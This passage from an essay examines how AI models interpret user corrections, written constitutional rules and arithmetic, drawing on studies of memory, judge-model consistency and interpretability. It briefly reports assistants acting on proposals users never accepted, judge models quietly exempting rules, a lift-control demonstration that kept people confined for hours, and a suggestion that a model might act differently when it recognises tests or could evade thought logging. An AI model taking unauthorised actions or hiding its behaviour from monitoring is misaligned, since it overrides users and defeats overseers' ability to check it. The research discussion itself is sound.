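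| A stored memory | A note that software can supply in later conversations | This user | The note is wrong, the software doesn't retrieve it, or the model doesn't act on it |
| Later training | The model's adjustable numbers | Everyone who uses the new version | The developer doesn't use it, or other people's feedback outweighs it |

In most assistants, conversation does not change the model's parameters. The correction "No, keep that" affects the next output because it is now part of the text the model uses to compute it. Even while the correction remains in that text, the model has to infer which cases it covers. In the puzzle game, a person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues describe this as forgetting an earlier repair, but the model may instead have applied the instruction only to the first pattern.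 "No, keep that" could likewise cover one file or every file that has no other copy, so it helps if the user adds her reason.

An assistant can carry a correction into a later conversation only if its memory records what it and the user settled. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested this with 160 scenarios and 800 test cases. In one scenario, an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without consulting the user. She accepts the offer in one version of the history and ignores it in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask her in the second.

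Chen and colleagues gave credit only if the assistant did the right thing in both versions of a pair, so an assistant that always acted or always asked would score zero. In their main comparison of four models with several memory systems, the best combination got 23% of the pairs right. Even with the whole history available, no model got more than 14% in that comparison, and DeepSeek-Flash reached only 16% when it could reason before acting. With one memory system, Qwen3.8-Flash acted on 26% of the ignored proposals but got only 13% of the pairs right, so most of its failures must have been something other than unauthorised actions, such as not acting on a proposal the user had accepted.

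The stored notes help explain the unauthorised actions. In two complete personal assistants, at least 86% of the ignored proposals that remained in memory were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user. The assistant then has a record of an agreement that the user never made and doesn't know about, so the expectation isn't mutual.

Recording who agreed to what helps a great deal. DeepSeek-Flash, allowed to reason before acting, got 7% of the pairs right when it was given only the content of the proposals, and 73% when it was also told whether the user had accepted each one. Chen and colleagues built an add-on that keeps such a record and checks it before any consequential action. With the whole history available, the add-on raised one model's score from 6% to 56%.

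The histories were artificial, and the models were mostly small, fast versions rather than the strongest available. It is also harder to tell whether real users have accepted a proposal or ignored it. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and didn't respond to another 24%.

Later training can make a correction last longest, but the user has the least control over it. Her objection to one deletion may reach the developer as a low rating, and the developer can't tell from the rating whether she meant A or simply wanted that file. If the developer trains the next model on many such ratings, the model may learn to keep only copies, to delete less in general, or to apologise more readily. The new model will also serve people who mean B and took no part in the conversation that changed it.

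## Do developers' written rules have one reading that models share?

In addition to using ratings, developers state what they want in written rules, including long documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. A rule helps only if the models trained on it, and whoever judges their answers by it, interpret it in much the same way. The question is again whether models disagree about a rule more than competent human readers do.

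### From a written rule to a trained model

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for turning rules into behaviour. Developers start with a model that follows almost any request and give it requests that could lead to harm. A copy of the model criticises each response against a randomly chosen principle, and the first model rewrites the response. After several rounds, developers train a new model on the rewritten responses. The new model then produces pairs of responses, a judge model picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle, and developers use these choices to train the new model further.

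Interpretation is involved when people choose the words of a rule and whenever a model criticises or compares responses. Under a rule to minimise harm, a judging model might count only physical injury in one comparison and include hurt feelings in the next. The final training step doesn't involve reading the rule, but it reinforces whichever interpretation the judging model used.

In one demonstration, GPT-4 had to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A deadly virus had put the city in lockdown, and a couple insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and stayed put, and it was still keeping the couple inside after sixteen hours, when one of them was crying. It treated confinement as a harm too, but rated the virus as worse. The First Law gives no way to compare the two harms.

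### Five readers of one rule

To measure such differences, He and colleagues took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and reworded each as a requirement on a single response. Five open models from three companies then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. If p is the share of readers who answer yes, their disagreement is the entropy

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

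This is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules this happened in more than 85% of them. One of those two required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

These figures make disagreement look greater than it is, because a conversation counts as dissent even if only one of the five models differs. If each model independently gave the usual answer 87% of the time, all five would agree in only about 50% of conversations (0.87⁵). For 85% of conversations to have a dissenter, each model's rate would have to fall to about 68%. So the models may largely agree on many of the 20 rules, but they agree much less on the two with the most dissent.

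No people judged the same conversations, and people would probably disagree about some of these rules too. For example, it's hard to say whether a pancake recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

### What the law can lend

American judges read statutes using rules of thumb called canons of interpretation. A paper by He and colleagues adapts twelve strategies from a handbook of these canons by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. The narrow strategy keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, while the broad strategy looks to the purpose of the rule. Suppose a rule forbids an assistant to delete files without permission, and a user says, "Delete the old drafts." One draft has gone untouched for a year, and only one copy of it exists. Under the narrow strategy, the user's instruction might count as permission to delete that copy. Under the broad strategy, the assistant should ask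 first, because the rule exists to prevent unwanted losses.

Where these two strategies gave opposite verdicts, all five models tended to favour the broad one when they had no guidance, though the tendency reversed for some rules. Telling the models to use the same strategy often reduced disagreement on the five most divisive rules, but no strategy worked for every rule. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve strategies removed more disagreement than it introduced.

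They also had one model judge responses under each of the twelve strategies and another revise five rules to bring the verdicts closer together. The table gives the average disagreement on 5,000 new conversations for the best revisions.

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
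| Respect privacy, property and reputation | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most found no substantial change of meaning in these five. But the first revision seems to require less than the original. A pancake recipe neither promotes nor opposes torture, so it satisfies the new rule but arguably not the old one.

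Another rewriting method turned the rule on long-term risks into a requirement for at least one original song or rhyme that promotes good behaviour. Readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a rhyme, but the original rule wasn't meant to require one. The method's revisions failed the human check. He and colleagues accept that consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a rule still matches its writer's intent.

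### Requests that set principles against each other

Even clear principles can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had models write more than 410,000 requests in which the two values conflict, including versions in which the user already favors one of them. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

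Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the twelve scores measured disagreement. In a varied set of 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced it among most of them.

These totals show how much models differ in behavior. They can't measure how differently models interpret the same text, because the companies train their models on different documents and the requests were designed so that no answer would be fully satisfactory.

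A second test used OpenAI's Model Spec to judge answers from five OpenAI models. All five broke the rules or left compliance unclear on 1.1% of ordinary requests from the collection, and on 5.1% of requests where the five had disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues suspect faults in the Spec in such cases, because at least one of five varied answers should normally comply. That is reasonable, although a request could also be so hard that all five models break a clear rule.

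The verdicts of the three judge models are better evidence about interpretation, since all three models had the same text, request and response. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. On average, two judges agreed 72% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 52% agreement, so they achieved (72 − 52)/(100 − 52), or about 0.42, of the possible agreement beyond chance, which statisticians usually call moderate.

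In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established theories violated factual accuracy. Educated people could easily disagree in the same way, and Zhang and colleagues had no human panel to compare with the model judges.

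### One rule alone and among fifty-six others

A single model can also read the same rule in two ways. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six judge models apply 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec to 500 conversations, first one rule at a time and then all together. In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the response suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when it saw all 57 rules.

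Each judge's verdicts differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules. Judges were nearly always more lenient when they had the full set. This included some of the rules OpenAI ranks highest, such as the one about acting within an agreed scope of autonomy.

Liao and colleagues also counted how often a judge's verdict on a whole set of rules conflicted with its separate verdicts on each rule. The rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Some of this rise could come from errors adding up across more rules. If a judge wrongly found a violation in 2% of its separate verdicts, and its errors were independent, it would find at least one violation in about 68% of flawless responses with 57 rules (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). Comparing verdicts rule by rule avoids this problem, so the leniency looks real.

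A judge model's leniency is sometimes justified. Lawyers read a statute as a whole, and a judge model that sees "Be creative" beside a rule about being concise likewise has good reason not to fault a short factual answer for lack of imagination. Leniency is more worrying when a developer intends a rule to have no exceptions and the judge makes one without saying so. Training one judge to be consistent reduced its rate of conflict from 71% to 38%, and rewriting the rules to state which take priority also helped.

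When written rules don't state their priorities, the response they favour depends on how the reader combines them. Suppose two principles favour response A and a third favours response B. A reader who goes by majority vote selects A, but one who ranks the third principle highest selects B. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes to keep the principles fixed, vary how they are combined, and treat the resulting disagreement as a measure of how much the text leaves open, in which case neither reader need be wrong.

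### Do principles apply themselves?

Better drafting may be unable to remove the need for judgement. Razeghi (2026) argues this in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, drawing on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. A principle can be perfectly clear and still leave open which features of a case matter, or how much weight it should have relative to another principle.

Razeghi relies on work by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, who examined the pairs of responses that annotators compare to produce training data. In some pairs, all the relevant principles favoured the same response, though annotators sometimes still disagreed. In a large share, the principles conflicted or favoured neither response, so the annotator had to choose, and the final label records that choice but not the reason for it.

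Many audits score a fixed list of responses to each prompt, whereas a model in use writes its own and may ask a question or refuse. Razeghi concludes that if no response can have a loss greater than L, the average losses in the two settings differ by at most 2L × TV. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the model produces the listed responses with the same frequencies as the audit and 1 if it never produces any of them.

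For example, suppose an audit lists responses to "Delete the old drafts", half of which delete the only copy and half of which keep it. If deleting it counts as a loss of 1, the average loss on the list is 0.5. A model that always asks first has a loss of 0. Because none of its responses are on the list, the total variation distance (TV) between its responses and the list is 1, and the audit's 0.5 does not measure the model's loss.

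This is a good argument for auditing the model's own responses. It doesn't show that auditors must use requests from deployment, because the formula assumes the same mix of prompts in both settings. An auditor could sample the assistant's own responses in the first twenty folders a thousand times and never reach folder 21. A test of whether models continue a rule in the same way therefore needs new cases as well as fresh responses.

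In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Nicholas Caputo agrees that principles are vague and proposes supplementing them with human decisions on particular cases, drawn from varied settings and cultures. Courts use earlier rulings similarly. A worked example in which an assistant keeps the only copy of a text would settle the folder 21 case for any model that recognised the resemblance.

Deciding whether one case resembles another also takes judgement. The OpenAI models in the stress test refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this contradicts the Model Spec, which includes an example of an assistant writing a business plan for a tobacco company without moral objections. Both requests concern public health, but the essay would argue for a false claim, whereas a business plan needn't contain one. Someone who thinks this difference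 matters won't treat the tobacco example as a precedent, and a rule about how to use precedents would also need interpreting.

So precedents help readers who already mostly agree on which cases are alike. Razeghi is right that principles don't apply themselves, but that doesn't mean readers will apply them differently, just as it didn't for sign-posts.

### Letter, purpose and silence

Developers give their models some advice on how to read the rules they write. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to resolve doubts by choosing the reading that makes the document most coherent, judging from the text, Anthropic's explanations and views on particular cases, and Claude's understanding of the company's broader intentions. This gives Claude some guidance on questions the text doesn't address. Some critics had complained that AI constitutions lack anything like the record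 of debate that helps courts interpret a statute, and Anthropic's explanations partly fill that gap.

OpenAI relies more on ranked rules. One of the highest requires the assistant to respect the letter and spirit of instructions, and OpenAI compares the assistant to a "conscientious employee" who may politely push back. In folder 21, the letter of the request permits deletion if "old" is read in one sense, but its spirit counts against destroying text that exists nowhere else.

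That rule is about instructions from users and businesses. Zhang and colleagues found that gaps in the Model Spec itself can cause trouble, as when a request has possible dangers that the document doesn't list. Refusing such a request goes against the principle "assume best intentions", and helping may go against the safety rules.

Anthropic's advice resembles the consistency part of Davidson's principle of charity, except that a model can follow the advice well or badly, whereas Davidson thought charity was unavoidable. The other part of the principle, which assumes that speakers are mostly right about the world, helps less with a constitution, because an interpreter can't observe the correct balance between helpfulness and caution the way they can observe a rabbit that a speaker is talking about. OpenAI's "assume best intentions" is charity in the everyday sense rather than Davidson's,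 since his interpreter could conclude that a user was consistent, well informed and malicious.

Coherence may also fail to pick out one reading. Suppose two models receive a request that the document doesn't mention, and one always puts safety first in such cases while the other always puts the user's freedom first. Both policies could be coherent, and only Anthropic's explanations or its views on similar cases could give a reason to prefer one.

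### Asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a word

Lawyers have begun to argue over whether courts should use language models to interpret legal texts. In two opinions from 2024, the American judge Kevin Newsom described asking models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Supporters say that models have learned from vast amounts of everyday language, are cheap to use, and may be less biased than people.

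*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) re-examined the supporters' own examples and found the results brittle and often arbitrary. They argue that a method is unreliable if small changes to the prompt or the system reverse its answers. If that happens with "landscaping", it could also happen with "harm" in a judge model's prompt, and the developer would then train on the result. But their examples come from a few early experiments and don't show that human judges' answers would vary less.

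Grimmelman and colleagues also doubt that even a perfectly stable answer would measure the right thing. A careful survey of people who buy breakfast cereal could give a stable figure for the surface temperature of the sun, but it would measure only their opinions. This comparison is less damaging for word meaning because, on a behavioural account, the way people use "landscaping" fixes what it means, whereas opinions about the sun don't affect its temperature. An accurate summary of that use would therefore be good evidence of the word's meaning. Supporters still have to show that a model's answer is an accurate summary, and Grimmelman and colleagues argue that they haven't.

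### People and models with the same rulebook

The most direct comparison with human readers comes from content moderation. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote a long document for each of several kinds of harmful content. The one on harassment has over 300 lines and includes decision steps, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. Three people and three leading models, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, used these documents to judge whether 392 conversations showed harmful intent. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each group of three was not unanimous.

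| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The models disagreed less than the annotators in every category, though the difference for harassment is only about two conversations out of 392. The gap for non-violent crime is large partly because the annotators tended to file a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without asking whether it also counted as non-violent crime. This was more a failure to follow the procedure than a different understanding of "crime", and more careful people might have done better. Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, think the document is too long for annotators to keep in mind.

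Similar training might explain some of the models' agreement, but the text they were given also affected it. On ordinary chatbot conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 cases per 1,000 with a one-paragraph definition and in 0.4 with the full document, a 57-fold drop. The rates are low partly because few ordinary conversations involve harassment. Berlin and Swanda didn't test the parts of the document separately, so we don't know how much the worked examples contributed to the drop.

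When rules are detailed, models can disagree less than trained annotators do. The studies of broader principles tested only models, so they don't show whether people would agree more than models do about what benefits humanity or what counts as an objective point of view.

Even with the full documents, the three leading models had 191 disagreements about ordinary conversations. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample and found that the models usually cited different provisions of the same document. For example, one model might apply a rule about slurs while another applied the exception for educational material. A person could settle most of these cases only by deciding for themselves how suspicious to be of the user.

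## Can looking inside a model settle what it means?

The evidence about models so far has come from what they do and write, but developers can also look inside them. They can read every number in a model, save its internal state halfway through a task, change that state and let the model continue. If an assistant's behaviour fits both reading A and reading B, its inner workings might settle which one it uses.

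### Kripke's argument about machines

Kripke thought that a machine's inner workings don't settle which rule it follows. He sketched the argument in a footnote to his book on Wittgenstein and developed it in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016) explains one of these lectures, working from a transcript, in *Kripke on Functionalism*. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, much like the states of a computer program. On one version of the theory, to multiply is to run a certain kind of program. Kripke asked what makes it true that a machine is running that program rather than another.

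A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't give the product of every pair of numbers, but we might say that it imperfectly carries out an ideal program with unlimited memory. However, every real machine sometimes makes errors and eventually breaks down, so a rival function also fits everything it ever does, as with quus. Burgess calls this function "nultiplication", which gives the product below some enormous limit and 0 beyond it.

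Kripke's main point is that "malfunctioning" doesn't name a physical property. A machine malfunctions only relative to a program that someone takes it to be running. The natural answer, that the machine would always give the product if it never malfunctioned, therefore already assumes a program. If the machine goes silent at the limit, it has failed as a multiplier, but it may be correctly running a different program. We overlook this because people designed our calculators to multiply. If a calculator had fallen from the sky, nothing in its circuits would determine what it was for.

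Learned models fall between the two cases. They have developers, but as Anthropic explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, developers find it hard to understand the strategies that models learn in training. A developer can intend her model to give correct sums, and that intention sets a standard for its answers. But she usually has no intention about what a particular part of the network is for. If she never thought about sole copies, her intentions also don't settle how the model should interpret "old drafts".

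### Can physics say what counts as working normally?

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that a minor addition to the usual account of computing avoids the circle. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, sets out Stabler's example, a simple conductor that passes on electrical pulses. If three pulses go in, three come out. On Stabler's definition, a system computes a function *f* when two things are true:

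1. there is a way to read its physical states as inputs and outputs of *f*; and
2. physical laws guarantee that, if it worked normally for long enough, each input would lead to the output that *f* gives.

The conductor therefore computes the identity function, which gives back whatever number it receives, even though nobody will ever send it a trillion pulses.

Ramos-Díaz supposes that the conductor can't carry more than ten pulses and gives no output for longer sequences. Its behaviour then also fits "quidentity", a function that returns numbers up to ten unchanged and returns 0 for anything larger. Stabler would say that the conductor isn't working normally when it receives eleven pulses. Ramos-Díaz answers that this assumes the conductor is meant to compute the identity function. If it is a quidentity device, it is working normally when it gives no output for eleven pulses, and it would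 be faulty if it passed them on.

A defender of Stabler can do better by describing the conductor without mentioning either function. Each pulse travels along it by the same process, which involves no counting. The longer sequence fails because of something else, such as heat damage. An engineer could discover this and predict what a thicker wire would do. This seems the best reply to Kripke, because it rests on a physical difference between the process that produces the outputs and the one that stops them.

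A Kripkean can still insist that the two processes together implement quidentity, and physics doesn't forbid that description. But by then both sides agree about what the conductor does and what it would do after any repair, so their dispute won't affect anyone who uses the conductor. Burgess also considers Lewis's appeal to naturalness, which he compares to a crystal splitting along its own planes when a jeweller taps it, but admits he can only respond with an incredulous stare.

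Ramos-Díaz draws a much larger conclusion, that human reasoning goes beyond anything physical. He argues that people plainly follow definite mathematical rules and that no physical fact can make this so. The argument depends on the first of these premises. People, like machines, give only a finite number of answers, and Kripke's sceptic doubted that even people's rules are definite. Someone who shares that doubt could equally conclude that people and machines are in the same position.

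The conductor is also an easy case, because heat damage is separate from the way it carries pulses. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that people's errors are different, because some of the dispositions that interfere with following a rule are lasting parts of the person. We therefore can't say that a person simply has a disposition to follow the rule and that other dispositions mask it. A man who always forgets to carry when adding has no separate fault like the conductor's heat damage. To find out whether models have one, researchers have to examine how they add.

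### How models do arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined how four open models completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of each network mattered, they first ran a model on the prompt but replaced one component's output with its output from a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this pushed the model towards the second prompt's answer, the component mattered. With everything else in Llama3-8B held at its average value, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on their measure.

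They then studied individual neurons, each of which holds a single number that depends on the input. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for the model to answer correctly. Many of these respond to simple patterns. One is strongly active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the model more likely to produce a number in that range as the next word. Others respond when one of the numbers in the problem is even or falls within some range.

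Several of these patterns together can give the answer, though no single one does. As a simplified illustration, suppose one neuron makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers ending in 8, and a third for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two make 158, 168 and 178 the best candidates. Of these, only 158 also fits the third, and it is the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a general algorithm nor plain memory of past sums.

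The researchers tested whether the model relied on these heuristics by switching off all the neurons that matched a given one. Accuracy on the prompts that heuristic applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. It didn't fall to zero, partly because the model uses several heuristics for each sum.

The model's wrong answers are especially relevant to Kripke's argument because they seem to come from the same process as its right ones. Nikankin and colleagues expected that the model might lack heuristics for the sums it got wrong, but those sums had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right. The neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. We therefore can't set the errors aside as outside interference with a mechanism for adding, and Handfield and Bird's objection applies to these models at least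 as well as it does to people.

The models are fairly old and the sums were short, with no number above 1,000 in Llama3-8B's prompts. The models also treat a number like 226 as a single unit, and Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently. They defined the types of heuristic themselves, so the patterns partly reflect what people find easy to recognise. Other researchers have found recognisable algorithms in small networks trained only on clock arithmetic, but it is unclear whether that result extends to general language models.

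### Does a bag of heuristics mean "plus"?

"+" could stand for addition even in a model that has no algorithm for adding, because addition is a function and people compute it in many ways. One person works column by column, while another adds 68 by adding 70 and taking away 2. Most adults remember that 7 + 8 is 15. We don't say that these people mean different things by "plus".

Even if Nikankin and colleagues had found a circuit for column addition, it wouldn't have proved that the model meant addition. The circuit would have handled only numbers short enough to fit in the model's input, so Kripke's sceptic could have called it a circuit for a version of quus that differs from addition only beyond that length.

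Knowing a model's method does help us predict how it will behave with unfamiliar numbers. Column addition, done without error, works for numbers of any length. But a neuron that favours answers from 150 to 180 doesn't help with an answer near 15,000, so we have reason to expect a collection of such neurons to produce errors outside the range of numbers used in training. This is consistent with the sharp break that Barman and colleagues found in small models trained on short sums, although it doesn't show that the same mechanism caused it.

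Looking inside a model can provide evidence about whether it will continue a pattern as its user would, but the standard for judging that continuation comes from what the user meant. If the model answers 5 to 68 + 57, the answer is wrong because the person who typed the question meant addition, regardless of what the model's neurons were doing.

### Reading goals and beliefs from internal states

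With the drafts, a developer cares more about what the assistant takes the user to want than about how it calculates. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a research programme for finding this out. Researchers would read a system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals, off its internal states. Finding which concepts are active isn't enough, because if "delete" and "only copy" are both active in the assistant, its goal could be to delete the only copy or to avoid deleting it.

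The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. For folder 21, the log might show a belief that the file is the only copy of its text, a goal of deleting superseded drafts, and a decision to leave the file alone. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows a looser sense of "belief" and "goal", in which even a thermostat has the goal of reaching a certain temperature.

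The project continues radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour as evidence. In 1974, David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Chalmers starts instead from the computational facts about a system, such as its parameters, internal states and training history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. Researchers can come close to having all the computational facts about a model, whereas nobody could collect every physical fact about Karl.

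They also need principles for inferring beliefs and goals from those facts. Chalmers finds two kinds in most theories. Under the first, a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with, so a state that is active whenever a file has a newer version represents that a newer version exists. Under the second, what a state represents depends on what it leads the system to do. Chalmers expects a good theory to use both, but says that nobody has a complete one yet and that theories based on use often leave the content indeterminate. So access to the inside gives the interpreter far more evidence than Davidson allowed, but interpreting that evidence still requires something like the principle of charity.

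One tool researchers already have is a probe, a small program trained to predict from a model's internal state whether some statement is true. In a study that Chalmers describes, researchers used probes on the internal states of a model trained to play Othello to identify which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the state for one square from black to white, the model's next moves fit the changed board. This is good evidence that the model represented the board, because the state both matched the board and affected play.

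In the drafts example, a probe can have the same problem as the user. Suppose the developer trains one to detect "superseded" from the assistant's state in the first twenty folders. In those folders, it would work equally well as a detector for "untouched for a year". She could separate the two by altering the part of the state that correlates with dates and checking whether the assistant changes its decision. But she could also do so without looking inside, by giving the assistant a file like the one in folder 21 and watching what it does.

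Looking inside a model is more useful when its behaviour is misleading. A developer whose assistant recognises obvious tests can't use more of them to learn whether it follows reading A only when tested. She might find an internal state that goes with recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the assistant switches to reading B. Even this may fail. Chalmers warns that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade thought logging.

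An internal state may also fall short of a definite belief. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised visitors to the tower to fly to Rome. But it didn't answer "Eiffel Tower" when prompted for the name of a tower in Rome. A log entry reading "believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would have been right for some questions and wrong for others. An assistant might likewise treat "old" as "superseded" when the user says "delete" but not when she says "tidy up".

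Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research of this kind counts against the view that models rely only on superficial statistics. They think models develop internal structures that work much like one kind of understanding, and the Othello experiment supports them. But even if a model has such structures, several descriptions of what they represent could fit equally well.

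### Several explanations of one network

Researchers often explain a network by claiming that it implements a simpler algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that such a claim is always relative to an alignment, which matches parts of the network with steps of the algorithm. The way people train and use the network fixes what its inputs and outputs stand for, but researchers have to discover what the states in between stand for. Quine's linguist similarly had some evidence about whole sentences but only hypotheses about the words in them.

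Take a network that tells whether exactly one of two statements, p and q, is true. It could check whether either is true and then rule out the case where both are. Or it could check for "only p" and "only q" separately. The two methods always give the same answer (1 stands for true and 0 for false):

| p | q | Either | Both | Only p | Only q | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
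| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers try to tell such methods apart with interchange interventions. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain neurons hold the value of "both". She runs the network with p and q both true, where the output is 0, but gives those neurons the values they had when only p was true. If she is right, "either" is still 1 and "both" is now 0, so the output should change to 1. An algorithm scores perfectly if the network responds as predicted to every such swap.

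In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on this task that was small enough that they could check every possible explanation of the kinds they considered. They compared only two candidate algorithms, but both got a perfect score, and each fitted several different sets of neurons. When they started from the network instead, they found many parts of it that could each do the whole task alone, and more than one consistent way to interpret each part.

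This is closer to Quine's thesis than the wolves in the snow were, because Méloux and colleagues had every fact about the network. More observations wouldn't have helped them choose between explanations; only a stricter standard could have. Their result comes from an exhaustive search of very small networks, so it doesn't prove that large models are equally open to rival explanations. The rival explanations also predict the same output for every input, like the ordinary and shifted schemes for files a, b and c.

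Two explanations of a network can both be true if they describe it at different levels of detail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have described networks both as circuits and as machines that step through a series of states. Méloux and colleagues counted explanations as rivals only if they aimed to explain the same behaviour, simplified it in the same way, and disagreed about the algorithm or its location.

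*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result. If researchers may use any map between a network's states and an algorithm's steps, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm that gives the same outputs. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states. Roughly, this means the network loses no information about the input, so a complicated enough map can compute any step of any algorithm from those states. Another is that changes to the internal state can produce every possible output.

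They also showed how misleading such maps can be in practice. Their task was to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. With powerful maps, they got perfect scores on untrained language models with random weights. A random model can't do the task, so the map must have produced the scores. Chalmers discussed a similar problem in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Hilary Putnam had argued that ordinary physical objects implement every simple abstract machine, on a definition that seems to require only some mapping from physical states to formal ones.

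Sutter and colleagues report that the problem goes away if the maps have to be linear, which roughly means they can only form weighted sums of the numbers in a network's state. Most researchers in the field already use linear maps. But there is growing evidence that models encode some things in non-linear ways, which linear maps would miss. Ruling out absurd matches can also still leave more than one match. Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms directly to groups of neurons, without first recombining the neurons through a powerful map, and still found several algorithms that fitted.

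So no one has shown that any restriction described here leaves exactly one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest either requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test, or accepting that more than one explanation may fit and asking only that an explanation help people predict and control the network. The second option seems reasonable for most instructions. A developer who can tell what the assistant will do with sole copies, and can change it, doesn't need to know which of two equivalent algorithms it runs.

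There is also some reason to trust simple maps. Sutter and colleagues found that they could get a perfect score with simpler maps as training went on, which suggests that training adds something to the network that a simple map can find. This reasoning resembles Evans's argument against shifted schemes of reference. But Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy is worth.

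### Translating between models

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that separately trained models have more in common than we might expect if their internal states could stand for almost anything. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a piece of text. Different models produce quite different lists for the same text, so we can't compare them directly. Jha and colleagues trained a translator on embeddings of different texts from two models, with no matched pairs and no access to the models themselves.

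The translated embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction as the second model's own embeddings of the same texts. The translation worked across models with different designs, sizes and training data. It worked well enough that someone who stole only the embeddings from a database could learn sensitive information about the documents behind them.

It is as if Quine's linguist had learned to translate from two libraries, without bilingual books or any chance to observe what speakers were talking about. The result supports Dennett's point about the crossword, since the relations among texts seem to constrain the translation tightly. It also goes further than the earlier work on bilingual dictionaries that Søgaard cites, because it covers whole texts. A Quinean can reply that all these models learned from human writing and so picked up habits that people already share. That would explain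 the agreement, but it would also be good news for users, because their own habits are among those the models learned from.

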